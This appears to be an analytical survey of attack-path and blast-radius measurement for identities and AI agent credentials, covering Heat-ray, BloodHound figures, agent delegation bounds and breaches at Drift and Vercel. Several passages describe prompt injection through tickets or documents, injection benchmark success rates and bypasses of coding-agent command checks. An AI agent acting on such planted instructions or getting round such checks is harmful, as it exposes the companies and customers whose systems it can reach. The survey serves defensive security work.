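Dunagan and colleagues built Heat-ray to find and reduce the risk of identity snowball attacks in one very large, unnamed organisation. They had some commercial interest in the subject, since a Microsoft security product then in beta testing automatically collected data that Heat-ray could use.

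Researchers built a graph of one organisation from eight and a half days of login records and a scan of its machines to find out who administered them. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, joined by about 4.5 million edges. More than 80% of the edges were group memberships.

Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in, and counted how many other machines an attacker could take over from each. From 981 of them, the attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines. This measurement compares blast radius with a threshold, and doesn't consider whether the attacker can reach tier zero. They argued that losing a large number of ordinary desktops is unacceptable even if the most important servers are safe.

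For confidentiality, the paper omits exact counts above 1,000. A thousand machines was about half a percent of the network, so the result doesn't show whether a typical attack would have stopped soon after reaching that many or spread to almost the whole network.

The count of 981 assumes the worst case, that people keep logging in to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues also tried the opposite assumption, that no login ever recurs and every computer destroys its stored ticket immediately. Starting from 100 random machines, the median attacker still took over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. Real login behaviour probably lies between the two assumptions, so the finding doesn't depend much on either. Both calculations assume that the attacker succeeds on every machine that a stolen account administers.

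### How Heat-ray chose its changes

A minimum cut needs a target to protect, and Heat-ray had none. It looked instead for a sparsest cut, which separates as many pairs of machines as possible for the effort involved. The quantity to minimise is

Σ c(e) d(e) / Σ x(s,t)

where the first sum is over all edges and the second over all pairs of machines. The cost of removing edge e is c(e), and d(e) is 1 if the edge is cut and 0 if it stays. The distance x(s,t) is the smallest number of cut edges on any path from s to t, so it is zero if the attacker still has an open path.

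For example, suppose that in a network of 1,000 machines, removing one edge stops all attacks from one laptop. This separates 999 pairs of machines. If removing five edges stops every attack from one half of the network on the other half, it separates 250,000 pairs, or 50,000 per edge. The five edges would be the sparser cut.

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so Heat-ray allows d(e) to take fractional values and searches from a random sample of nodes. This took just under a minute on the 2007 graph. Heat-ray estimates the benefit of removing an edge by counting the shortest paths that cross it. This count can miss longer routes, but Heat-ray recalculates it after each round of changes.

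Every edge starts with a cost of 1, although some are much harder to remove than others. In each round, Heat-ray proposes 900 removals, each of a single edge or a group of edges that share a node. The administrator can accept a proposal, reject it or give no opinion. Heat-ray treats an acceptance as a sign that the removal's cost is lower than its benefit, and a rejection as a sign that it is higher. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, then estimates the cost of every other edge from 12 features, such as the number of accounts and machines connected to each end.

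The learned costs made little difference at first, when the best changes were obvious. In the third to eighth rounds, a version of Heat-ray without the learned costs left an average of 21% more machines from which an attacker could launch a large attack.

### A calculated fall of 96%

After ten rounds, the number of sampled machines that could reach more than 1,000 others had fallen by 96%, to 41 of 1,000. Dunagan and colleagues compared this result with those of simpler rules that could make at least as many proposals of the same kind.

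| Changes | Machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| Remove administrative rights from groups with many members and many machines | more than 500 |
| Limit each powerful account to logging in on one machine | more than 775 |
| Both simple rules together | more than 240 |

The rule for large groups removed the rights of 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 group changes that Heat-ray found, but was much less effective. Choosing edges by their effect on the whole network therefore mattered more than the number of changes. Heat-ray's first round contained only 78 changes, and Dunagan and colleagues attribute most of its effect to nine that removed administrative rights from groups, some with thousands of members. Most changes in later rounds restricted where powerful accounts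 could log in.

The 96% figure was calculated on the graph. After working with the organisation's IT staff, the researchers wrote rules for acceptable changes, and 1,745 of Heat-ray's 9,000 proposals met them. The researchers then deleted the edges in those proposals from the graph and counted again. The organisation did remove some of the edges and fix problems as the researchers found them, but the paper contains no second measurement of the live network.

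The disruption to people's work is also uncertain. One rule removed a large group's rights over a machine, except for members who had logged in to it during the eight-day record. An administrator who needed the machine once a quarter could easily have had no login in those eight days, and so would have lost the rights.

### SpecterOps' figures from its customers

SpecterOps has data from more organisations but has published less about how it measured them. Atkinson (2025) reports in *From Access to Attack Paths* that every BloodHound Enterprise deployment to that date had at least one unprivileged identity with a path to critical resources, and that on average 70% of unprivileged users had a path to a high-value target. Atkinson is SpecterOps' chief technology officer, and the article is sponsored content.

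The claim about every deployment is easy to satisfy, because one exposed account among tens of thousands is enough. It presumably refers to what the software found before any repairs, since SpecterOps describes a customer that had removed all its paths to tier zero.

Two articles by Atkinson define the 70% figure differently. In the 2025 article, the targets include business-critical systems as well as domain and cloud administrators. *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, in Cyber Defense Magazine, reports that "over 70%" of users in an Active Directory domain can reach tier zero. Adding targets can't lower exposure on the same network, so the 2025 definition should normally give a higher number. The results may be similar because the customers or dates differ, but the similarity is a reason to treat 70% as a rough figure.

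Atkinson's magazine article also reports that SpecterOps analysed 2 billion abusable relationships and concluded that fixing 0.02% of them, the choke points, would prevent most attacks. An average domain or cloud tenant had about 3.5 million such relationships, so 0.02% would be about 700. A large company could manage that many fixes, though they would take more work than a reader might expect from the percentage.

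Other field data also supports the view that a small share of edges matters most. Nine changes produced much of the effect in Heat-ray's first round. The real organisation's graph that Ngo studied had 1.2 million edges and a minimum cut of eight, though the organisation may need some of those eight.

The claim that cutting one choke point severs an average of 17,000 paths is harder to interpret. Atkinson doesn't say whether two routes from the same user count once or twice, and path counts grow quickly when a network contains duplicate routes. The 17,000 could represent thousands of users or far fewer users with many routes each. The average also doesn't show how many users lost their last path.

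Atkinson does not give the number of organisations, the collection dates or the method in either article. The direction of the sampling bias is also unclear, because companies that buy attack-path software may have less secure networks than others, or more secure ones because they take security more seriously.

### When the software changes

SpecterOps' results also depend on which version of BloodHound produced them. The tool had a few types of edge in 2016 and more than 130 by 2025. When SpecterOps added edges between on-premises accounts and the matching cloud accounts, BloodHound found many paths to a domain administrator in some networks where it had previously found none. Those paths already existed, but earlier versions couldn't represent them.

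Software changes can also remove false paths. BloodHound used to treat a trust relationship between two domains as control, although it may only let users from one domain log in to the other. SpecterOps says this often produced false paths, and it has since redesigned these edges. An average that combines results from several versions can therefore change even if no customer changes anything. A fair comparison over time would rerun the current software on the old data, as far as that data allows.

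### How much a reduction is worth

SpecterOps says its customers often cut their tier-zero exposure by more than 30% in the first 30 days. In Cyber Defense Magazine, Atkinson reports an average risk reduction of 35% but does not define "risk" or say how long the reduction took. An exposure of 70% would fall to about 46% if cut by 35%, but to 35% if cut by 35 percentage points.

Exposure has to fall a long way to stop an attacker who can try several accounts, and neither change is large enough. If an attacker takes over five randomly chosen users, the chance that at least one has a path to tier zero is 99.8% at 70% exposure, 95% at 46% and 88% at 35%. The same calculation for Heat-ray's final result, with 4.1% of machines still dangerous, gives 19%.

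### Verizon's attack graphs

In its 2026 report on data breaches, Verizon used attack graphs collected from organisations and found that 16% of the organisations had about 80% exposure. It explains this as "an 80% or better chance" of an intruder with low-level privileges compromising a key administrative account or piece of infrastructure.

If 16% of organisations have exposure between 80% and 100%, the other 84% would have to average between 64% and 68% to match SpecterOps' overall average of 70%. Because each of those organisations is below 80%, most would have to be close together. That is possible, but the two companies may also have measured different populations or defined the targets differently. A median and a full distribution would resolve much of this uncertainty.

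Verizon's figure may not be independent evidence either. Verizon doesn't name the supplier of the graphs when discussing them, and it uses the terms "exposure" and "Tier Zero" much as SpecterOps does. If the data came from SpecterOps' customers, the two figures would partly describe the same networks.

Both companies also treat exposure as a probability. Atkinson writes that an attacker who phishes a random user has a 70% chance of fully compromising the enterprise. That would be true only if every path worked and every high-value target gave full control. If each path had four steps, and each step had a 90% chance of success, the attacker's chance from one random user would be 46%. An attacker who could start from several users might have a chance well above 70%.

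Fruge (2026), who works for XM Cyber, a rival vendor of attack-path software, draws stronger conclusions from Verizon's data in *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in*. He writes that Verizon modelled the environments, although Verizon says only that the graphs were "collected from organizations". He also argues that companies spend too much effort on patching, because patches address only about 10% of the techniques for gaining privileges, while better management of permissions addresses 65%. Both percentages are based on counts of entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. They don't show how much of any real network's exposure each kind of repair would remove.

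Verizon and Heat-ray agree on one problem, which is powerful accounts logging in to less protected machines. Verizon lists such logins by tier-zero accounts among the ten most common attack paths in its data. Nearly two decades earlier, most of the proposals in Heat-ray's later rounds were to end such logins.

### Figures for non-human identities

The measurements so far count users or machines, so they don't show how much a typical AI agent's credential can reach. The closest figure is for non-human identities, a category that includes service accounts and automated programs. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management 2026* (2026) cites research by Entro Labs that found more than 5.5% of these identities on Amazon's cloud platform were full administrators. In some organisations the share was as high as 18%.

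A full administrator's own permissions already cover the cloud environment, so it doesn't need an attack path. The 5.5% is a minimum for the share of these identities with complete reach, because it leaves out those that could get there indirectly. An AI agent that inherits an existing service account could start with this much authority. But the figure covers many kinds of automated account, and a company might give its agents more or less authority than the average.

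### How many companies use these tools

For its 2026 report, SpecterOps commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 541 cybersecurity decision-makers in six countries, all at organisations with at least 10,000 employees. Of these, 35% said they had fully implemented a product for managing identity attack paths, up from 21% in 2025. Another 30% were researching or evaluating one.

The previous year's survey, by SpecterOps (2025), had 518 respondents. With samples of this size, a rise of 14 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone, provided the two groups were comparable. The figure also depends on what was asked, since 54% in 2026 said they used automated tools to discover attack paths. Both surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own employers and leave out smaller companies. The results are evidence that the practice is spreading among large companies, but they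 don't show whether it works.

### From lower scores to fewer breaches

There is much less evidence that lower exposure leads to fewer or smaller breaches. When Dunagan and colleagues published, they knew of no identity snowball attack on a large enterprise's internal network, so they had no attacks to compare with their scores.

Atkinson mentions that 90% of the breaches the security company Mandiant recently investigated involved Active Directory in some form. Atkinson also says that about 95% of enterprises rely on Active Directory, so a share near 90% would be unsurprising even if attackers did not single it out.

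Verizon's incident data is more useful because it covers what intruders did. In a subset of incidents with enough detail, 20% involved extracting credentials from a Windows machine, often from the memory where login sessions leave them, and only 9% involved exploiting a software flaw to gain more privileges. Attackers therefore use the login-session edges that these graphs contain. But Verizon presents the incidents and the attack graphs separately, so the data can't show whether intruders got further in organisations with higher exposure.

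A direct test of these metrics would measure exposure and blast radius in many organisations, then record how far later intruders got in each, including intruders stopped early. It would also have to control for other differences between the organisations, because a company that removes attack paths may improve its monitoring at the same time. Insurers and incident-response firms see enough break-ins to attempt this, if their clients agreed to share graphs from before the attack.

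## Scores proposed for AI agent credentials

A blast radius depends on where the search starts, and an AI agent often gives an attacker several starting points. These include the agent's own credential, any other credentials it can read, such as a key in a file, and any separate identities its tools use to connect to other systems. If the agent directs subagents, which are agents that do parts of its task with their own credentials, those credentials are starting points too. The agent's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from any of these starting points.

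In the example company, the coding agent (A) starts with only its own credential, five edges from the identity administrator (T). If the company adds a support tool that runs under E7's identity, the distance falls to two edges, because E7 can reset the operations administrator's password. A search from the agent's own credential would miss this shorter path unless someone had added E7 to the starting set.

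Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, bases blast radius on an agent's effective capabilities, which include delegated tokens and services that act for it. A warning in the agent's prompt does not remove any of these capabilities. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes among the authority a company grants an agent, the authority the agent can reach through active credentials, and the authority it exercises. In the simulator built to test this idea, however, granted and reachable authority are identical because the simulated agent has no credentials or delegation paths that extend beyond what it was granted.

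### Acting under someone else's identity

On some platforms, the permissions of the person using an agent hardly affect what that person can reach through it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent's maker can have it connect to other services with the maker's own credentials. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives the example of an employee who may use such an agent but has no access to the company's sensitive cloud resources. The agent's maker does have access, so the employee can reach the resources by asking the agent. The cloud service checks the maker's permissions and has no record of the employee.

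Each setting looks reasonable by itself, because the employee is allowed to use the agent and the maker needs the access. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), an interview study, a healthcare governance professional describes the same worry, that a colleague without clearance could obtain patient records through an agent made by someone who has clearance.

Suppose the operations administrator (O) builds an agent like this for all eight employees. E8, who had no path to anything, can now ask the agent to act with O's credentials, but a blast radius calculated from E8's own permissions would still be zero.

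An edge from the agent to O's whole account might overstate what E8 gains, since the agent offers only the tools that O set up. Someone who can edit the agent has more control, because they can change its instructions and tools while it keeps using O's credentials. A more accurate graph would therefore have separate edges for the right to use an agent and the right to edit it.

Some agents are open to anyone with the link, without a login. If such an agent uses its maker's credentials, a stranger can act through an employee's identity. The company's graph has no principal that represents the stranger, but an analyst can add an "anonymous" node with an edge to every public agent and search forward from it.

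### One blueprint, many agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities. It creates them from a blueprint, which defines the agents' basic configuration and holds the credential for all of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that an agent logs in through two exchanges. Its software first presents the blueprint's credential and specifies the agent identity. Entra returns a token for the blueprint's principal, and the software exchanges that token for one in the agent's name.

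Individual agents can't have their own credentials. This stops an attacker from adding one to an agent's identity, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can repeat the exchange for every agent made from it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (one organisation's Entra directory), and each agent identity can have a user account with a mailbox. One stolen credential could therefore give an attacker 501 identities in a single tenant, counting the blueprint's own principal.

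The damage can also cross tenants. If a supplier publishes a blueprint and its customers create agents from it, an attacker who adds a credential to the blueprint at the supplier can log in as the customers' agents. Agents can also inherit permissions from the blueprint that don't appear on their own identities, so a reviewer who checks the agents one at a time would miss those permissions. Microsoft doesn't let companies give agents some of the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but it allows others with wide access, including Exchange Administrator and Azure DevOps Administrator.

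A company needs two blast-radius figures for an Entra agent, one for the theft of a token for that agent and one for the theft of the blueprint's credential, which lets a thief act as any of the blueprint's agents. If the agent's machine stores the blueprint's credential, the larger figure also applies when the agent misbehaves.

### What BloodHound leaves out

SpecterOps added Entra agents to BloodHound Enterprise in July 2026. The extension connects a blueprint to its agents and the agents to their existing Entra principals, so a search can continue into the rest of the graph. It also covers Copilot Studio agents and Power Automate flows, which are workflows that agents can start. It draws an edge from an agent to another identity only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the permissions of whoever is asking.

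The extension doesn't yet record who shares a connection, what access a connection gives an identity, or who can run a flow but not edit it. Shamir also lists gaps for Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. These include Foundry's agents, their identities and the links between agents.

These gaps, like any missing edge, can only hide paths. If the graph omits the people who may run a flow, the measured exposure is too low. If it omits the link from a connection to an identity, the search stops at the connection, so the measured blast radius is too low and the software may wrongly report no path to tier zero.

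Suppose O's new agent works through a flow that uses O's connection. All 12 principals outside tier zero, now including the new agent, can reach T. If the graph omits the link from the connection to O, it shows only 10 of the 12 reaching T, because E8 and the new agent seem to have no path.

Shamir defends the omissions because a graph is useful only if its edges represent real control, and guesses would add false paths. That's sensible for planning repairs, but for a worst-case estimate, the company should list the agents whose connections BloodHound can't follow and mark their blast radius as unknown instead of low.

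### Where a definition stops

Researchers also disagree about how far along a path to count. Jarmak's definition covers what an agent can affect before it needs a new authorisation decision (a check on whether a principal may do something). *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader definition that includes every resource accessible in a permission graph.

In the example, the agent's code runs under the build account (B) and requests a secret, and the vault checks B's permissions. If the search treats this check as a new decision and stops there, the agent's blast radius is only the repository (R), B and the ticket system (K). But the vault will approve the request, because it can't identify the code's author. A worst-case search should stop only at a check that would block the attacker, and under that rule the agent reaches all eight nodes.

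Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, follow every path between an agent's tools. One tool leads to another if its output fits the other's input, or if a value it returned, such as a credential, later appeared in the other's input during test runs. Their blast radius is

BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

where m is the set of tools the agent may use, e is the tool from which the attacker starts, and H is the set of high-risk tools. The attacker picks the starting tool that gives the highest result.

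On three benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools, PRISM's method of choosing tools reduced this figure from 100% to 15.9%, and agents still completed 78.2% of the tasks. The result assumes that an agent can never call a tool the company hasn't granted. The graph contains only tools, so it would include the coding agent's right to change R but not the build account that later runs the code.

### A budget that shrinks with each delegation

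*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) calculates a maximal blast radius for each position in a delegation chain, which runs from a person to an agent and then to its subagents. Each principal in the chain has a scope that lists the resources it may use and the kinds of action it may take. When one principal delegates to another, software outside the AI model gives the new principal only the permissions that both the delegator and the new principal's role allow.

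Each principal also has a budget. The company gives every resource r a score, blast(r), from 0 to 1, and sets a ceiling β_max on the total the session may use. If β_used is the amount already used, the maximal blast radius of the principal at position i is

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_used(pᵢ)}

R(pᵢ) is the set of resources in the principal's scope. The blast radius therefore contains the resources in scope whose individual scores fit within the remaining budget.

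By default, a resource's score gives 40% weight to the number of people and systems affected, 40% to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. A customer's personal record gets 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on these measures, for a score of 0.72. Muruaga's default also lowers the ceiling by 30% at each delegation. The table applies this to the five resources scored in the paper, assuming all five stay in scope, the person starts with a ceiling of 1, and nobody has used any budget.

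| Position in the chain | Ceiling | Resources that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.00 | Production database (0.88), external email (0.78), customer record (0.72), team document (0.40), calendar entry (0.14) |
| Agent | 0.70 | Team document, calendar entry |
| Subagent | 0.49 | Team document, calendar entry |
| Subagent's own subagent | 0.34 | Calendar entry |

Muruaga writes that the default makes the bound strictly decreasing. The ceiling does fall each time, but the set of resources can stay the same, as it does here from the agent to the subagent. The set also doesn't show what a principal could damage in total. The person's set contains both the database and the customer record, but using either leaves too little budget for the other.

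Muruaga proves that no principal's maximal blast radius can exceed that of the principal before it in the chain. Delegation can't add resources to the scope, raise the ceiling or reduce the amount already used. The remaining budget therefore can't grow, and any resource that fits a subagent's budget also fits its parent's. The result holds only if each subagent inherits the amount its parent has used, each resource keeps the same score throughout the chain, and attackers can't tamper with the software that enforces the limits.

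Muruaga tested an implementation on 99 chains of two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result. The larger experiments tested the system's rules for blocking actions, not the blast-radius formula. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, the rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks succeeded, because each needed only one action within the agent's scope. Changing the repository in the example also takes only one action within scope.

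### Testing the theorem on the example

Suppose the coding agent creates a subagent that can only write to R. The agent's scope contains R and K, and the subagent's contains only R. If both resources fit the budget, the maximal blast radius is two resources for the agent and one for the subagent, as the theorem requires.

An attacker who controls the subagent can still change the code that the build account runs. From there, the attacker can reach the vault (V), the customer database (D), the operations administrator, T and the backups (S). The subagent reaches seven nodes in total, only one fewer than the agent.

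The theorem is correct, and the subagent's blast radius would be no larger than the agent's even if both included everything further along the paths, because fewer starting permissions can't lead to more places. But the theorem doesn't support Muruaga's guarantee that the subagent's scope and budget limit the damage from its compromise. Here the subagent's scope is one repository, yet the damage includes tier zero.

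The limit on delegated permissions fails because the malicious code reaches the build account as content, and the subagent never delegates anything to that account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a delegation graph, in which authority should narrow at each step, from a provenance graph, which records where content comes from and where it can go.

The company could include this danger in R's own score. A score of 0.40, the same as a team document's, is within the subagent's ceiling of 0.49, so the path stays open. A score of 0.88, the same as the production database's, exceeds even the agent's ceiling of 0.70. This closes the path but also prevents both the agent and the subagent from doing any coding. The company would do better to reduce what the build account can reach, then lower R's score.

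*Agent-ZTA* (2026) sets a similar limit on delegated authority, but a policy can also block actions within that limit based on the state of a principal earlier in the chain. In one worked case, a principal loses write access but keeps read access after a signal that an agent earlier in the chain is degraded. The principal's credentials and the limit don't change. A rule like this would protect the example company if the signal came before the subagent changed the code.

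### Adding up likely compromises

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, combine reach with the chance that an attacker gets in. Their work covers online services in general, but the formula can include agents:

BR_node = Σ p(x) B(x), over all compromise points x

Here p(x) is the probability that an attacker compromises x during a chosen period, and B(x) is the weighted reach of x, counting x itself. With the earlier weights (20 for T, 10 for D, 5 for S and 2 for V) and a 1% chance of compromise for each of the 12 principals, the sum is 3.66.

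The sum counts a loss once for every principal that could cause it, so it can be too high. Taipale and Lainio therefore also calculate the exact expected loss, which multiplies each asset's weight by the probability that an attacker compromises at least one principal able to reach it. If the compromises are independent, this gives 3.50 for the example. The gap between the sum and the exact figure grows with the probabilities of compromise. If each principal has a 10% chance of being compromised, the sum is 36.6 and the exact figure is 23.8. At 20%, the sum is 73.2, about twice the total value of the company's assets.

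Probabilities let an analyst factor in how easily an agent can be fooled. If the coding agent's probability rises to 20% while everyone else's stays at 1%, the agent accounts for 69% of the sum. But the analyst has to supply the probabilities, and a low one can make a disastrous credential look minor. B(x) alone is the better measure for the worst case.

The choice of attacks matters even more. Taipale and Lainio leave out software supply-chain attacks and movement that doesn't use credentials. In the example, this removes the edge from the repository to the build account and the edges from the six employees who instruct the agent. The agent and those employees then contribute nothing, and the sum falls from 3.66 to 1.07.

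The model also includes the issuer, the root from which a group of principals gets its credentials. An Entra blueprint is the issuer for its agents. Suppose a blueprint has a 1% chance of compromise and 250 agents, each with a weight of 1. It adds 2.5 to the sum. If the company splits the agents evenly among five blueprints, each with the same 1% chance, the total is still 2.5, even though one stolen blueprint credential now exposes 50 agents instead of 250, an 80% reduction in the worst case.

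Several services may also accept tokens from the same issuer, which lets an attacker bypass the boundaries between them. Taipale and Lainio add a correction for this. They warn that adding up each service's reach can count the same loss twice if one service gives access to another.

They tested the method by designing networks with it. In 195 of 230 small synthetic cases, choosing the boundaries and the credential structure together gave a lower score than choosing the boundaries first. On a graph of 32 services built from public records of a test application, expected losses were up to 36% lower than without any boundaries. The compromise probabilities in these tests were invented, so the results compare designs under shared assumptions and don't predict real losses.

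### Distance across the organisation

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, measures how far apart an agent's permissions are in the organisation. The model arranges departments and their resources as a tree. The distance between actions a and b on two different resources is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, starting from 0 for the whole organisation, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. Each level closer to the top makes the distance four times larger, apart from any change in F. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

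An agent's direct radius is the largest distance between any two of its own actions. Its effective radius is the same measure taken over its own actions and those of every agent it can influence. Parisel draws an influence edge between two agents if the distance between their relevant permissions reaches a threshold θ and either one can write something the other reads or the two can communicate directly.

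In Parisel's illustration, one agent can write to a rate feed and a queue, both in the finance department. Finance is at depth 2 and F is 1.75, so the agent's direct radius is 1.75/32, or 0.055. A second agent reads the queue and can also read a signing key in engineering. The smallest unit containing both departments is at depth 1, so the first agent's effective radius is 1.75/8, or 0.219. A reviewer who checked only the first agent's permissions would miss the connection to the signing key.

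These radii measure spread rather than harm. An agent whose only permission is to delete the production database has a direct radius of zero, because it has no second action to compare. Parisel acknowledges that the measure doesn't distinguish reading a resource from destroying it.

The influence graph can also miss a dangerous path. Suppose the build account could read only R and write only to the customer database. The subagent that writes to R could then plant code that alters the database. Parisel's formula determines whether to draw an edge from the distance between what the subagent writes and what the build account reads. Both are R, so the distance is zero and any positive threshold removes the edge. The subagent's effective radius would leave out the database.

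Direct communication doesn't have this problem, because the formula then compares all of both agents' actions. Neither case accounts for stolen credentials. The build account in the original example can read the operations administrator's key, but Parisel's rules add an edge only where one agent writes what another reads or where the two communicate, so T would not appear in the agent's effective reach. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and hasn't tested it on a real one.

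### A single score out of ten

The security scanner agent-bom gives each known software flaw a blast-radius score from 0 to 10, according to its documentation page *Blast Radius*. The score combines the flaw's severity rating, the estimated chance that someone will exploit it, whether it is on the US government's list of exploited flaws, the number of affected agents, the number of exposed credentials and the range of tools an attacker could use. The page doesn't give the weights of these factors.

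A score like this can help a team decide which software to update first, but it mixes how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. A score of 5 could mean a likely attack on an unimportant agent or an unlikely one that would give an attacker access to the whole company. Counting credentials also ranks ten keys to public data above one administrator's key.

An agent with no known flaw in its software gets no score, even though an attacker could still take it over through a malicious instruction in a document. If the coding agent's software had a flaw, its single credential and few permissions would still tend to keep the score low, as with the Permission Creep Index. agent-bom has a separate feature that searches for movement from one server to others through shared agents, but the published list of inputs to the score doesn't include its results.

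### A report card for the coding agent

A company could report the separate results instead. The first column of figures below uses the graph as recorded. The second adds an edge that the company's software missed: an automation in the ticket system acts with the operations administrator's credentials whenever someone updates a ticket. The last two columns show the results if a person must first approve the agent's changes to R, assuming that person refuses anything malicious. All four leave out T's own edges, as before.

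| | As recorded | With the missing edge | With review | With review and the missing edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | R, K | R, K | K | K |
| Effective reach | 8 nodes | 8 nodes | 1 node | 4 nodes |
| Sensitive resources reached | V, D, S | V, D, S | None | S |
| Weighted sum | 37 | 37 | 0 | 25 |
| Can reach tier zero | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shortest path to T | 5 edges | 3 edges | None | 3 edges |
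| Who can instruct the agent | E1 to E6 | E1 to E6 | E1 to E6 | E1 to E6 |
| Edges to cut | A to R | A to R, and K to O | None | K to O |

The last row lists the edges the company would cut to keep the agent away from T and all three sensitive resources. In the recorded graph, cutting R to B would also work. Cutting V to O would protect T and the backups, but the agent could still reach the vault and the customer database.

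The row for who can instruct the agent is probably incomplete. The agent reads tickets, so anyone who can write one might be able to influence it, including customers with no account in the company's graph.

The missing edge shortens the path from five edges to three but doesn't change the effective reach or the weighted sum, because the agent could already reach everything through the repository. More importantly, it makes the recommended repair inadequate. After the company removes the agent's right to change R, the agent can still update a ticket, take over the operations administrator's account and reach T. The card should therefore also list any connected systems that the company's software didn't examine, starting with those the agent can use directly.

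### What human review assumes

Review changes the agent's result more than anything else in the table, but only if the system enforces it. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, which stops the change. In *Bounded Agents*, approval also covers one exact action and works only once, so an agent can't get a harmless change approved and then substitute another.

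*AuthorityLens* (2026) counts a control as reducing authority only if it removes a route to an outcome or requires more principals to take part in the remaining routes. The study applied this test to 599 possible outcomes in 13 configurations of three coding agents, and found ways around the command checks in two of the agents, Codex and OpenCode.

In the example, the effect of review depends on who reviews the changes. If the reviewer is independent of the six employees who instruct the agent, only the build account, E7 and the operations administrator can still reach T without anyone else's help, so exposure falls from 10 of 11 principals to 3. If each of the six can approve the changes they asked the agent to make, review adds no second person to their paths, and exposure falls only to 9.

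The reviewer also has to recognise malicious code. If a reviewer misses 5% of malicious changes and the agent submits 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming the misses are independent and the reviewer doesn't become suspicious. Muruaga's experiments can't provide an estimate of this error rate because they simulated the human approvals. The company should therefore report that the agent can reach one node if the reviewer refuses every malicious change, and eight if the reviewer approves just one.

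## Incidents compared with what a graph would have shown

After a break-in, companies sometimes publish the attacker's route in enough detail to compare it with these metrics. In 2025 and again in 2026, attackers stole tokens that customers had given to an AI product. Also in 2026, researchers got an agent to misuse access it already had, without stealing anything.

### Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of them connect it to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in someone's account with a token instead of a password. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held its customers' tokens.

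An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. The attacker used them to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about August 8 and August 18 (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

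One of them was the internet-services company Cloudflare (2025), which reconstructed the attack hour by hour. On August 12, the attacker used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed the kinds of data stored there. Over the next few days, the attacker took some data from customer-support cases, counted the records and checked Salesforce's usage limits. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They took no attachments, though Cloudflare doesn't say whether the credential could have opened them. The company found no intrusion into its own services.

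Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

The attacker needed only one edge to get from the stolen credential to the support cases. Cloudflare could have had that edge in its graph, because it used the chatbot on its own website. It probably would not have had the edges leading to the credential, because they ran through Salesloft's GitHub account and Drift's cloud environment, which belonged to another company. It probably would also have lacked the edges leading out of the support cases, because nobody had listed the tokens in them. If Salesforce counts as one resource, the credential's blast radius is 1 without those tokens, and 105 if all 104 worked and each gave access to a different account.

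The security company Sophos (2025) also used Drift, but had not connected it directly to Salesforce. It says this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. The supplier and the theft were the same, and the main difference was one edge in the graph, between Drift and Salesforce. Sophos still had to ask its own suppliers whether Drift had exposed them, and one had not yet answered.

The tokens' limited reach also reduced the damage to email accounts. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were at risk, and the attacker could not have used the tokens to read mail in other accounts at the same organization.

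### One employee's consent at Vercel

Context.ai offered a workspace where AI agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026, it detected an intruder in its cloud environment. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the intruder probably also took users' OAuth tokens, including one that gave access to the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

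According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, got into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. The attacker then decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and which often include passwords and keys. That makes at least four edges from the token to the variables. The path may have been longer, because Vercel describes the last steps only in general terms.

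Vercel calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive" because of how it stored them, but they could include database credentials and signing keys. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later, and Vercel reports decryption only of variables without that setting. Vercel also confirmed, with GitHub, Microsoft and others, that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, but it doesn't say whether the attacker could have reached those packages.

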